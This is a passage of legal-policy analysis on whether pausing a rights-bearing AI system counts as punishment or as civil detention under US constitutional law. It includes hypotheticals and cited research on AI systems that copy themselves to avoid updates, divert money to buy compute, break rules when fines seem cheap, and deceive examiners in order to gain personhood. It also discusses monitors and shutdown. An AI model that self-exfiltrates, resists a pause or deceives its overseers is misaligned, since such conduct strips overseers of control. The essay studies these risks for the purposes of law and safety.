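They regard due process as a minor concern, but advise regulators to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. The timing matters because procedural due process gives more protection to what someone already has than to what they hope to get. A developer still waiting for approval has a weak claim to a hearing. Anthropic had customers and contracts for Fable 5 when the letter arrived, so its claim was stronger. The government could answer that it may act first in an emergency.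 In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, but only because the owner could sue afterwards and make the city prove that the food was bad.

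## Would pausing a rights-bearing AI be punishment?

A developer that challenges a pause defends its own property, contracts and speech. If the law recognised the AI system itself as a person, a pause would take away the system's own liberty, and its lawyers could argue, as Hendricks did, that the government was punishing it, despite the civil label.

### Why Alexander and Simon turn to detention law

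In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon start by separating two kinds of legal person. A state creates corporations and may dissolve them, so an AI system with corporate status would raise no new problem. A natural person, such as a human being, has rights that the state recognises but did not create. They ask what would follow if an AI system belonged to the second group. They suggest that candidates should be able to reason, act autonomously, keep a persistent identity, and make and keep promises, and perhaps that they should be sentient. Their argument then has five steps:

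1. Such a system would have a fundamental right to continue existing, comparable to the human right to life.
2. This right would protect its persistent state and its single identity, and would forbid permanent deletion.
3. A pause that preserves weights and state leaves all of these intact.
4. The pause does stop the system from acting in the world, so it restricts liberty, which governments may restrict for public safety if they follow fair procedures.
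5. The relevant law is therefore that of commitment, quarantine and pretrial detention. The law of execution and justifiable homicide would apply to deletion.

To support the third step, they point out that digital systems run on clock cycles and so stop briefly all the time. On this view, a pause is only a longer gap than usual. They add that a government must choose the least restrictive measure that achieves its aim, so it could not justify deletion if a pause would be enough.

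The fourth step understates what a pause takes away. Alexander and Simon call liberty a "lesser and derogable right", a ranking they take from international human rights law. American constitutional law ranks it higher. In *Hendricks*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that freedom from physical restraint is "at the core of the liberty protected by the Due Process Clause". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, a January 2026 post in the Future of Citizenship newsletter, made a similar case for an off-switch. But it described suspending an AI system as a "severe violation" of the system's rights that safety might justify, which fits American law better.

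Alexander and Simon then balance interests using a 1976 Supreme Court test, which weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest. Courts use this test to decide how much procedure a person should receive, not whether the government is punishing them. Alexander and Simon distinguish preventive pauses from reactive ones, which follow a serious harm and lead to a trial, but they never apply the factors that courts use to tell prevention from punishment. They cite *Hendricks* only in a footnote, as a precedent for confining people based on a prediction.

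The omission matters because a government could pause an AI for either purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists disabling AI agents, destroying them and confiscating their assets among the sanctions that might make them obey the law.

### Three invented pauses

Imagine three federal statutes, each of which lets a government agency pause a rights-bearing AI while keeping its weights and state.

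- Under the first, a system that schedules cargo at a port fails a safety test. In a simulation, it copied itself to an outside server to avoid an update. The agency pauses it for 30 days while engineers look for the cause, and a judge reviews the order in the first week.
- Under the second, a system that handles payments for a bank diverts customers' money to buy itself computing power. The agency pauses it for a year. The statute declares that the pause should teach other systems what happens to thieves.
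- Under the third, a system that runs a warehouse fails the same test as the port system. The agency pauses it with no end date. Nobody reviews the order and nobody works on the fault.

No court has decided a case like these, so the answers below are inferences from cases about humans, based on the seven factors Goldberg listed in 1963.

| Factor | Port system: 30 days, with review | Bank system: one year, as a lesson | Warehouse system: no end, review or repair |
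|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Total but short | Total, for a year | Total and unlimited |
| History | Resembles quarantine (contestable) | Resembles a prison sentence | Resembles commitment or banishment (contestable) |
| Guilty state of mind | The statute requires none | Theft implies intent, if a court can find it (contestable) | The statute requires none |
| Retribution and deterrence | Neither is an aim | Deterrence is the stated aim | Neither is stated (contestable) |
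| Conduct already a crime | No | Yes, if criminal law covers AI persons | No |
| Another purpose | Safety while engineers investigate | Preventing another theft | Safety |
| Excess | Probably not | Yes, if engineers fix the fault before the year ends (contestable) | Probably, because nobody checks whether the danger remains |

The bank system's lawyers might not need the factors, because a court first asks what the legislature intended. Under the 2026 restitution decision, a law that Congress meant as punishment is still punishment even if it also has a protective aim. The government could answer that deterrence is not always punitive, since the Court allowed civil fines to deter in *Hudson*. But Justice Kennedy wrote in *Hendricks* that when the government confines someone, general deterrence is reserved for the criminal system. A statute that confines one system to deter others would therefore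 probably count as punishment.

The result could change if the statute mentioned only safety and it was the head of the agency who said, at a press conference, that the pause was meant to teach a lesson. Seling v. Young suggests that a court would treat such a pause as bad administration of a civil law.

### Restraint that nobody experiences

Alexander and Simon believe that a paused system neither experiences its confinement nor ages. If they are right, a year's pause is less severe than a year in jail, which helps the government argue that the pause is not excessive.

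A pause may still be a restraint even if the AI does not experience it. The law took away Cort's citizenship automatically while he was living abroad, whether or not he noticed, and the Supreme Court still treated the loss as punishment. A hospital that kept a patient under anaesthetic for a month would have confined her for a month. A pause is more restrictive than jail in one respect, because a prisoner can still write letters, talk to a lawyer and help prepare an appeal.

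Alexander and Simon also claim that a paused system gives up no future opportunities. This is plausible for a 30-day pause, since the port system could probably return to the same work. After ten years, the port might have closed, newer systems might do the job better, and some of the people it had worked with might be dead. A short pause is therefore much milder than jail because the system experiences nothing while paused, but a long pause is only somewhat milder because of these losses.

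A court would find little guidance in history. No government has ever paused a person, and although people have always switched off machines, they did not regard those machines as persons. The government's lawyers would compare the pause to quarantine, and the system's lawyers would compare it to banishment, since a paused system has no contact with anyone.

### Finding a state of mind

Prosecutors and courts currently look for criminal intent in humans. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver instead. If the bank system were a person, a court would have to decide whether the system itself meant to steal.

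A court might be able to do this without deciding whether the system is conscious. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) attribute goals to AI agents in a "purely behaviorist sense", meaning that the agents act in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results. Judges already infer human intentions from conduct. Records might show that the bank system had looked for unmonitored accounts and taken small sums from each.

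An AI system may also leave a written record of its reasoning. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) collected more than 6,000 cases in which language models broke a purchasing rule, and in 96 per cent of them the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. Such a record would help a prosecutor, but it is weaker than a confession, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

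The difficulty of proving intent could help the government. Under this factor, judges look at whether the statute requires a guilty state of mind, and a legislature that doubted one could be proved might leave the requirement out. The law would then look more civil for a reason unrelated to its purpose.

### Can a pause deter other systems?

Justice Thomas reasoned that Kansas could not have meant to deter people who were unable to control themselves. A government might similarly argue that threats do not work on software, so a pause cannot be a deterrent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* supports part of this argument.

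Salib and Goldstein model a conflict between humans and a capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For the humans, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. If both sides ignore each other, each receives 3,000 points. If both attack, each receives 1,000. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing. The numbers are illustrative, but any numbers in the same order would make attacking the better choice for each side, whatever the other does.

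A system in this position already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Threatening to shut it down for breaking the law therefore gives it no further reason to obey, just as threatening execution gives none to a prisoner who already expects to be executed.

They argue that a right not to be shut down does not reliably solve the problem alone. In their example, humans respect this right but still make the system work for them, and the arrangement produces 1,500 points for the system and 3,500 for humans, a total of 5,000. Both sides can accept this, because the system would get only 1,000 from a fight and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone. But if the total falls to 3,999, no division gives the system more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The system would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

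This is a difficulty for Alexander and Simon, who expect a guarantee of continued existence to make AI systems more willing to accept a pause. They answer that the rights of natural persons may be reliable enough, because a state cannot legally withdraw them at will. Their answer helps only if courts would enforce such rights for a system the public feared.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A system that profits from trade has something to lose, so the government can fine it or exclude it from certain transactions, with small penalties for small offences. They would set the penalty by how far the offence helped the system escape human control, so it could be severe even when nobody was harmed. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, likewise expect that sanctions against AI systems that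 own property would show other agents what the law prohibits.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that giving AI systems rights would make it possible to deter them with legal penalties. If so, a government that had recognised the bank system as a person with property and contracts could hardly claim that the system could not be deterred.

Experiments on existing models give mixed results. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and told them that the law required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was firm and the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve complied every time. When the prompt added a $2,400 fine and said that detection was unlikely, five still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent. For some models, the fine apparently worked as a price for breaking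 the rule. Compliance also broke down when models learned that another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit. However, the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment does not show how a system would respond to a threat against itself.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions in a simulated town left the punished agent's behaviour unchanged, while other agents committed fewer crimes. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that in games where players could pay to punish one another, contributions to the group fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment.

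Evidence that pauses do not deter would not make the bank system's pause regulatory. The statute authorizing it would still have a punitive aim, and a pause that deters nobody is harder to justify as anything except retribution.

### Excess and retraining

A paused system cannot harm anyone, so any pause is rationally connected to safety. The government would therefore win on that factor in all three cases, and whether the pause is punishment would depend mostly on whether it is excessive for that purpose.

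The agency could perhaps have let engineers test the port system with no outside connections. Alexander and Simon suggest that some systems might stay active in a virtual environment if the risk of escape is low. If the agency never considered such options, a judge might suspect a wish to punish, as Justice Breyer did in *Hendricks*. But a short pause with prompt review has the kind of limits that persuaded the majority in *Salerno* and would very probably count as regulation.

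The warehouse system's best evidence that its pause is punishment is that nobody is trying to repair it. Breyer expected a legislature that confines someone for a treatable abnormality to provide the treatment. Retraining looks like the equivalent for an AI system, but it alters the system directly, whereas a patient in group therapy has to take part and can refuse to change. Retraining may also alter the goals by which the system would judge whether the change was an improvement. Alexander and Simon want courts to apply their strictest scrutiny to retraining. They think that some of it would resemble education and some would be what Schwitzgebel calls "brainwashing", but they do not say how to tell the two apart.

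One workable way to distinguish treatment from deletion, again an inference, is by how much of the system changes. Removing the warehouse system's tendency to copy itself, while leaving its other goals and its memories alone, would resemble treatment. Replacing all its goals would be closer to deletion, because the right to continued existence partly protects a persistent identity, so the government could not answer a complaint of neglect by turning the warehouse system into a different one.

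Even if nobody repaired it, the warehouse system might fail to prove that the pause was punishment. The statute states no punitive aim, the system's lawyers would need "the clearest proof", and the Court allowed Kansas to confine people whom nobody could treat. But Kansas had to review each case every year. A judge could infer punishment from the lack of any review here, but could also conclude that the agency was careless and the pause still served safety. The system would have a better claim under substantive due process.

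### What could stand in for the mental condition?

A pause that is not punishment still needs a sufficient reason, and *Hendricks* ordinarily requires something besides danger before the government may confine a person indefinitely. Alexander and Simon give this requirement little attention. They consider procedural due process more relevant and note that the Court arguably weakened substantive rights in 2022, when it overturned the right to abortion. But Louisiana lost Terry Foucha's case because it lacked a sufficient reason to hold him, and a fairer hearing would not have given it one. A pause could fail for the same reason even if it followed every step they propose.

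Four things might fill the gap. All four are inferences from the human cases.

The most promising counterpart to the mental abnormality required in *Hendricks* is a diagnosed fault. Suppose a warehouse AI agrees not to copy itself, and engineers then find in repeated tests that it copies itself whenever it detects an update. This is close to the "serious difficulty in controlling behavior" that the U.S. Supreme Court required in *Crane*. One failed test would not be enough. Engineers would also need evidence of the fault apart from the dangerous behaviour, or they would repeat the circular reasoning that Washington's psychiatrists warned about in *Hendricks*.

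Pausing a system because of a diagnosed fault is hard to reconcile with Alexander and Simon's criteria for personhood, which include reliable moral conduct and the ability to keep promises. A system that meets them resembles the responsible adult whom Stephen Morse would leave free until that adult commits a crime. A system that cannot keep a promise might never become a person. The best reply is that a fault can appear after the law has recognised the system as a person. Human beings remain persons when they lose control of themselves, and Alexander and Simon insist that a state cannot take away personhood. A diagnosed fault could therefore justify pausing a system that had once been reliable.

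The second possibility is infection. An attacker might plant malicious code that spreads from one AI system to every system it communicates with. The danger would not depend on the infected system's choices, so pausing it would closely resemble quarantine, and the government would not need to show a mental condition. Quarantine would be a poor comparison for a system that is dangerous because of what it decides to do.

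A criminal charge could justify holding the bank system until its trial, as in *Salerno*. The government would have to charge it promptly, drop the announcement about a lesson, and end the pause if a jury acquitted it.

The last candidate is exceptional power. The Future of Citizenship post compares advanced AI to the mutants in the film *X-Men*, some of whom can start fires with their minds. It criticises the film for ignoring the need for reasonable limits on them, and argues that human rights law does not require everyone to have identical rights. Power may be a good reason for registration or supervision, but as a reason for confinement it is only another name for danger. Accepting it would let a state lock up a virologist because of her expertise.

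If none of these applies, whether the pause is lawful depends on how long it lasts. The rule in *Hendricks* concerns indefinite confinement, so a court might uphold the port system's 30-day pause on evidence of danger alone. However, the short detentions the Court has approved usually followed an arrest. On the thirtieth day the agency would have to identify a fault, bring a charge or switch the system back on. The warehouse system's pause would be unlawful. A judge who believed the system could kill thousands of people might rely on the word "ordinarily" to make an exception. Justice Stevens came close to this in *Salerno*, but he was considering a brief detention and a virtually certain killing.

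### When a long pause amounts to deletion

Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between pausing a system and deleting it. A critic could object that this difference disappears over time. A human detainee eventually dies, and until then suffers visibly, which gives lawyers and relatives a reason to keep asking for release. A paused system neither dies nor visibly suffers. An agency could keep renewing the pause for a century and calling it temporary, without ever deciding to end the system's existence.

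Alexander and Simon accept part of this, so they want regular reviews. They suggest that the right to continued existence may itself require such reviews, and that the government should have to justify each extension. They would also ask the government to check whether new techniques could correct the fault without harming the system's autonomy. A pause, unlike an execution, can be reversed, so a reviewer who finds a mistake after twenty years can still correct much of it.

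The reply is convincing if someone has the power and the means to resume the system. An agency might pause two systems on the same day. Staff maintain the first system's data and hardware, and a court hears its case every year. The second system's data sits on ageing disks that nobody checks. After fifty years neither has run, but only the first has a real prospect of running again. That prospect is a better test than the number of years. By that test, the first system has lost only its liberty, while the second is close to deletion from the first day of its pause.

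### What the comparison assumes

A court could apply the factors to an AI without a theory of machine consciousness, because they mostly concern a statute's aims and burdens. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that it is unclear what punishment means for agents without bodies, which is a possible objection to these comparisons. But courts have found punishment in measures that leave the body alone, such as the loss of citizenship, and they can convict and fine a corporation, which has no body or feelings.

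It is unclear whom the government pauses when it pauses an AI, because thousands of copies of a language model can run at once from the same weights, each in a different conversation. If one copy working at a bank steals money, pausing only that copy would do little for safety when the others share its flaw. If each copy is a separate person, pausing them all would confine thousands that stole nothing because of what one did, and the government would need evidence about each of them. If all the copies are one person, pausing a single copy hardly restrains that person.

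Alexander and Simon acknowledge this problem, but they think a persistent identity would be easier to establish in some robots, such as one that stores its long-term memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, with no backup. They need to assume only that such a robot survives a temporary pause on that hardware, and they leave open whether the same weights and state would be the same person on another machine. The comparison with a human detainee is reasonable for this kind of robot, but if a model ran as thousands of copies, a court would first have to decide how many persons were before it.

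## What the regulatory label removes and what remains

Once a court has decided which system is before it and accepted that the pause is regulatory, the system's lawyers can no longer invoke the constitutional guarantees that apply only to crimes and punishments. Human detainees lose the same guarantees when a court calls their confinement civil, so their cases are the best guide to which protections an AI person would keep.

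### Guarantees that belong to the criminal process

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused in "all criminal prosecutions" a jury, a lawyer and the chance to confront opposing witnesses. Mendoza-Martinez won because Congress had punished him without a criminal trial. That argument fails if the measure is not punishment, however much liberty the person loses. The Supreme Court held in 1976, in a case about minor military trials, that the possible loss of liberty does not by itself make a proceeding a criminal prosecution.

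Due process can sometimes entitle detainees to a lawyer and to question witnesses. In *In re Gault* (1967), the Court held that children had both rights in delinquency hearings that could lead to confinement, even though the state called the hearings civil. The Court relied on how closely those hearings resembled criminal trials, so the decision is less helpful to someone whose hearing looks like a medical or technical review.

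The regulatory label also removes the criminal standard of proof. Frank Addington's mother asked Texas to commit him after he was arrested for threatening her. The Texas Supreme Court held that the state need only show that commitment was more likely than not to be justified. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) called that too little, because a mistake harms the patient far more than it harms the state. But he did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which he doubted psychiatrists could provide. He also thought a mistaken commitment was easier to correct than a mistaken conviction, since doctors keep observing the patient and family and friends take an interest.

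*Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left experts and legislatures to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion. Burger's point about correcting mistakes is especially weak for a paused AI, which does nothing for staff to observe and may have no family. Engineers can study its stored weights, but only if someone assigns them to.

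The rules against double jeopardy and ex post facto laws also depend on the label, and Hendricks lost his claims under both because the Court classified his commitment as civil.

The Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments is narrower than its wording suggests. In October 1970, James Ingraham, a Florida junior high school pupil, was slow to follow a teacher's instructions. Staff held him over a table and hit him more than twenty times with a wooden paddle. He needed medical treatment and missed several days of school. In *Ingraham v. Wright* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Amendment did not protect him, because it was historically meant to protect people convicted of crimes. Justice White objected in dissent that the ruling denied a child the protection that a prisoner beaten for breaking the same rule would have.

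The majority answered that pupils go home every day, that other people can see how teachers treat them, and that they can sue over excessive force. These points don't fit a locked institution very well, and the majority left open whether people confined in mental hospitals could rely on the Eighth Amendment. It added that due process is the relevant guarantee when a state punishes someone without a conviction. Due process may protect a detainee better, since it forbids any punishment before conviction, cruel or not. But the detainee first has to prove that the treatment is punishment, which was the difficulty in *Bell v. Wolfish*.

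### Allen v. Illinois and the right to silence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to compel anyone "in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a proceeding to declare someone a "sexually dangerous person" was a criminal case. Prosecutors in Peoria County had charged Terry Allen with unlawful restraint and sexual assault, then asked a judge to declare him sexually dangerous. They had to prove a mental disorder that had lasted at least a year, a propensity to commit sex offences, and at least one actual or attempted assault. A person declared sexually dangerous went to a maximum-security psychiatric institution run by the prison authorities. He could apply for release at any time but had to show that he was no longer dangerous.

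The judge ordered Allen to submit to examinations by two psychiatrists. At trial, the judge excluded Allen's statements to them but let them give opinions based on those statements. Both said that he was mentally ill and inclined to commit sexual assaults. The victim also testified, and the judge found Allen sexually dangerous.

Allen argued that he should have been free to say nothing. A person in any proceeding, civil or criminal, may refuse to give answers that could help convict them later. A defendant in a criminal case may also refuse to testify at all. The Illinois Supreme Court had already protected Allen's first right by barring the use of his answers in any later prosecution. He could claim the second only by showing that the commitment case was itself criminal.

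Allen lost five to four. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, applied the *Ward* test and found no "clearest proof" of punishment. Illinois had called the proceedings civil, and it was required to offer treatment and release anyone who was no longer dangerous. The assault mattered mainly as evidence of Allen's mental condition. Rehnquist said it "might well be a different case" if Allen had shown that he lived under essentially the same regime as felons who needed no psychiatric care. The record contained almost nothing about that, and *Seling* later made such evidence much harder to use once courts have upheld a statute as civil.

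Allen also claimed that due process required a right to silence even in a civil case. Rehnquist answered that procedural due process aims to prevent mistakes, and that silence does not make a diagnosis more accurate, since psychiatrists who cannot question a patient know less about him. The right exists because the state should have to build its criminal cases without forcing the accused to help.

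Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the proceeding was criminal in substance. A prosecutor started it and had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant who lost went into the prison system. If a goal of treatment was enough to make the proceeding civil, he wrote, a state could pass a "dangerous person" law to match every part of its criminal code. He cited an Illinois man whom the state had confined for five years under the same Act, though his original charge carried less than a year in jail.

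Stevens's best argument was that Illinois gave people facing ordinary psychiatric commitment a right to silence, and a state commission had found that this did not seriously hinder commitment. That made it hard to believe that the state needed compelled answers from Allen. Stevens also quoted one of the psychiatrists, who reported that Allen sometimes lied and wanted the court to find him sexually dangerous because he preferred that to a criminal trial. Compelled answers may therefore be less reliable than the majority supposed.

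### What due process still requires

Due process and equal protection do not depend on the regulatory label. According to the encyclopedia article *Cruel and Unusual Punishment*, they apply to everything a state does, whether or not it is punitive.

Due process ordinarily requires notice and a hearing, but the hearing may be modest and may come after the government has acted. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials decided he had recovered. He argued that they should have held a hearing with live evidence before stopping the payments. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It set out the balancing test that Alexander and Simon borrow, which weighs the private interest and the risk of a mistake against the government's interest. Courts also consider how much another safeguard would reduce that risk and what burden it would impose.

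Officials already gave people in Eldridge's position a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply in writing. The decision depended largely on medical reports, which are easy to assess on paper. Anyone who eventually won received the missed payments. The Court upheld the procedure even though more than a year usually passed between the last payment and a decision after a hearing.

A paused AI would have a stronger claim than Eldridge, because a government can repay withheld benefits but cannot restore a lost year of activity. Much of the evidence against the AI would consist of test results, which resemble medical reports and may not need live witnesses. A dispute about why the system behaved as it did in the test would be harder to settle on written evidence alone.

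Habeas corpus, which the English Parliament codified in 1679, lets civil detainees as well as convicts ask a court to make the jailer justify their confinement. An AI system that is switched off could not file the petition, but courts already allow a "next friend" to file for a prisoner who cannot.

Equal protection prevents a state from giving one group of detainees worse procedures without a good reason. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Court ruled against New York because the state committed prisoners at the end of their sentences without the jury review it gave everyone else facing civil commitment. An AI person could make a similar argument if the government paused it but let a rival system with the same fault keep running.

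Finally, the length and conditions of confinement must bear a reasonable relation to its purpose, which is the rule that decided *Foucha*.

| If confinement is punishment | If a court classifies it as regulatory |
|---|---|
| A jury must convict, for any serious offence. | Due process requires a hearing, but not ordinarily a jury. |
| The government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. | Indefinite commitment requires at least clear and convincing evidence. |
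| The Sixth Amendment guarantees a lawyer and the chance to confront witnesses. | These rights come from a statute or, in some cases, from due process. |
| The accused may refuse to testify at all. | The detainee may refuse only answers that could support a later prosecution. If the state has barred that use, the detainee must answer. |
| The government may not try or punish someone twice for the same offence. | It may confine someone again if it proves present danger and any other condition the law requires. |
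| A new law may not punish past acts. | A new law may cover people who are dangerous now because of an existing condition. |
| The punishment may not be cruel and unusual. | The government may not punish at all, and confinement must fit its purpose. |

Legislatures often give detainees more than this. Illinois gave Allen a jury if he wanted one, a lawyer, cross-examination and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kansas gave Hendricks much the same. After *Addington*, either state could lower its standard of proof to clear and convincing evidence by ordinary statute. Legislatures routinely make such changes. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in *Hendricks* that Kansas had already altered the notice period and changed which official starts a case. A legislature can therefore later remove some of the protection that makes a civil scheme look fair when a court first reviews it. Detainees could challenge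 the amended law, but they would again need "the clearest proof" that it was punitive.

### Applying the list to a paused system

Engineers investigating a dangerous AI would want to read its logs and examine the patterns of activity inside it. If the pause is regulatory and nobody plans a prosecution, *Allen* suggests that the system could not object on Fifth Amendment grounds. If the system might later face trial, as the bank system might, the law would have to keep prosecutors from using what the engineers found.

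The right to silence might not cover these materials even in a criminal case, because it protects communications and not physical evidence. In 1966 the Supreme Court let police take a suspect's blood over his objection, and a system's weights seem closer to blood than to testimony. A log of its reasoning is more like a diary, and the right does not usually protect a diary that its author chose to keep. But the system hardly chose to keep a log if its developer trained it to write its reasoning down, as may have happened. Questioning the system in an isolated environment would most resemble Allen's interviews. Alexander and Simon raise the possibility that AI persons might have a right to privacy that limits continuous inspection of their internal states, but they leave the argument for later work.

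The agency could also pause a system more than once. If a judge cleared the port system in March and the agency paused it again in June, double jeopardy would not apply. Texas had committed Frank Addington temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times before the civil commitment that the Supreme Court reviewed. The best argument against the second pause would be that a court had already decided the same question on the same evidence. Civil courts have rules against reopening a decided question, but the agency could avoid them by pointing to something new, and a software update in May might be enough.

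If Congress required every AI to pass a test for self-copying, the ex post facto ban would not protect a system that had run without incident since before the law passed, any more than it protects people infected before a new quarantine law. The ban should apply if the law instead paused every system that had ever copied itself, even if copying was lawful at the time, and nobody asked whether the system was still likely to do so. Hendricks lost his ex post facto claim partly because Kansas had to prove his present condition.

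An AI system that is switched off cannot take part in its hearing. A criminal court may not try a defendant who is unable to understand the proceedings or help with the defence. Civil commitment has no such general rule, and Kansas's original Act expressly covered people whom a court had found unfit to stand trial. The regulatory label would therefore make it easier to hold a hearing while the system was off. Its lawyer still could not ask it what had happened, which increases the risk of a mistake, a factor in the *Mathews* test. Two partial remedies are to let the system record its account before the pause, if there is time, or to run it briefly with no outside connections.

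### The procedures that Alexander and Simon propose

Alexander and Simon propose a special procedure that borrows from quarantine, commitment and prison review. A trusted AI without personhood would monitor the others and temporarily disable any that showed published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to switch the system back on, and the system could appeal. Each AI person would name an agent in advance, either a human or a specialised AI, to represent it while it was unconscious. The government would keep a register of these agents, and the board would appoint one for any system that had not chosen. If security allowed, the disabled system could attend the proceedings in a virtual environment.

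Panels of experts would review the rules at fixed intervals, and further hearings would reconsider each pause. The government might also have to spend a certain amount each year on finding ways to return paused systems to society. A system that had already caused serious harm would be tried under a higher burden of proof, and the penalties could include permanent alteration and deletion.

The designated agent is the most useful of these ideas, because it solves the problem of the absent client in a way courts already use for incapacitated people. But a board that both appoints the system's representative and decides the system's case could favour agents who cause little trouble, so a court or a public defender should make the appointment. AI members of the board would also need checking, since some might share the fault under investigation.

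For the monitor, they suggest something like Scientist AI, a design proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero. They describe it as meant to have high intelligence but few lasting goals and few ways to act on the world. Being able to switch off other systems is a very significant way to act, so the monitor would fit the design better if it only raised the alarm and a human official, or a simple automatic mechanism, carried out the pause.

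Alexander and Simon expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part. They cite commitment laws for sex offenders, no-fly lists, risk scores for reoffending and a Chicago "heat map" of people likely to be involved in violence, and conclude that a fair system is probably possible. These precedents show that governments act on predictions, but they show little about whether the predictions are accurate. Several of them are controversial because of their mistakes.

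### A duty to report oneself

All AI persons would also promise to report themselves if they detected dangerous goals or behaviour developing in themselves. Alexander and Simon raise but do not settle the question of penalties for those that stay silent and then cause harm.

The duty to self-report can be tested against the right to silence. The nearest human example is L. O. Ward, who was required to report his own oil spill. The government could use the report to fine him because the fine was civil, but the same law kept the report out of criminal cases. *Allen* has a similar structure. The duty would probably be valid if it led only to a regulatory pause and prosecutors could not use the report.

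The proposal does not clearly separate those consequences. If the bank system reported that it had begun diverting money, the report would lead to a pause and then, because customers had already lost money, perhaps to a trial. Unless the law barred prosecutors from using the report, the system could refuse to make it, and the government could not simply punish the refusal. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have helped incriminate him.

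The duty to report a dangerous goal works better for a system that has done nothing wrong yet. Having such a goal is not a crime, so reporting it would not ordinarily incriminate the system, and Congress could make silence an offence. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system knew about the goal. Engineers who could prove this from the system's internal states might have found the goal without a report. A system that plans to escape also has the strongest reason to keep quiet, so the duty is most useful for honest systems that notice their own faults.

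### Would rights prevent a shutdown?

Bengio opposes AI rights because he expects them to get in the way of safety. He told the *Guardian*, in an interview quoted by Future of Citizenship, that frontier models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon attribute the same worry to DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, historian Yuval Noah Harari and physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark coordinated the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI.

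Bengio's statement is too broad as a description of American law. Human beings have rights, and governments still quarantine them, commit them and jail them before trial. The statement is much more accurate about deletion, which Alexander and Simon agree would be legally difficult. But they overstate the opposite case when they conclude that the law poses "no substantive obstacles" to an off-switch, because an indefinite pause would ordinarily need a reason besides danger, as *Hendricks* requires for people.

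Alexander and Simon also argue that critics should compare granting rights with withholding them. Without rights, officials would have less paperwork, but a capable system that expected to be deleted would have more reason to resist. The argument draws on the off-switch game, a mathematical model from 2017. On Alexander and Simon's reading, a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose, so a credible promise to preserve it and review its case would make it more willing to accept a pause.

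This is plausible for a system that trusts the promise and has goals that can wait. It gives no reason to expect cooperation from a system that must act now or fail, or from one that is confident it can escape. Alexander and Simon think that systems that cannot be aligned with human values would probably not qualify as persons, and so would have no right against being switched off. But this does little to address the critics' main fear, which is that a system might deceive its examiners, qualify as a person, and show its real aims only when the state could no longer withdraw its personhood.

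Another good argument from the critics is that a person with rights can go to court, and a judge might suspend the pause while the case continues. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures in this way, but at the request of a company, Anthropic. Developers can already ask a court to stop a pause, so giving AI systems rights would add a second challenger with different arguments. That matters most when the developer agrees with the government and would not have sued.

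### How long the safeguards would take

Whether rights would be dangerous in an emergency depends largely on which safeguards come before the pause. The estimates below are inferences from human cases and assume the statute lets officials act first.

| Safeguard | Delay before the pause | Time needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Published signs of danger | None, if the agency wrote them in advance | None |
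| Notice | None, because it can accompany the order | Minutes |
| A judge's first look at the evidence | None, or perhaps an hour if the statute requires a warrant | About two days, the usual limit after an arrest without a warrant |
| A designated agent | None | None if the system has chosen one, otherwise a day or more |
| A hearing on clear and convincing evidence | None | Several days to several weeks |
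| Habeas corpus and appeals | None, unless a judge suspends the order | Weeks to months |
| Periodic review | None | A hearing at each interval |
| A criminal trial | None, if the government may hold the system until then | Months |

Human law supports acting first. Police may arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have probable cause, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Ingraham* when it refused to require a hearing before each paddling. Even if a pause counted as punishment, it could still come in time, because the government could seek to hold the system before trial, as it held Salerno. Of the safeguards in the table, only the warrant could be too slow. An hour's wait for a warrant is short when police want to search a house, but a system copying itself to other servers could finish in that time.

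Most of the delay would therefore fall on systems waiting to resume. Suppose a fault affects 10,000 copies of a model, the law treats each copy as a separate person, and each hearing lasts an hour. A single board sitting day and night would need almost fourteen months to hear every case. One hearing on the shared fault, followed by short individual hearings for copies that claim not to have it, would be much faster. The harmless copies would stay switched off with the dangerous ones until the board reached them.
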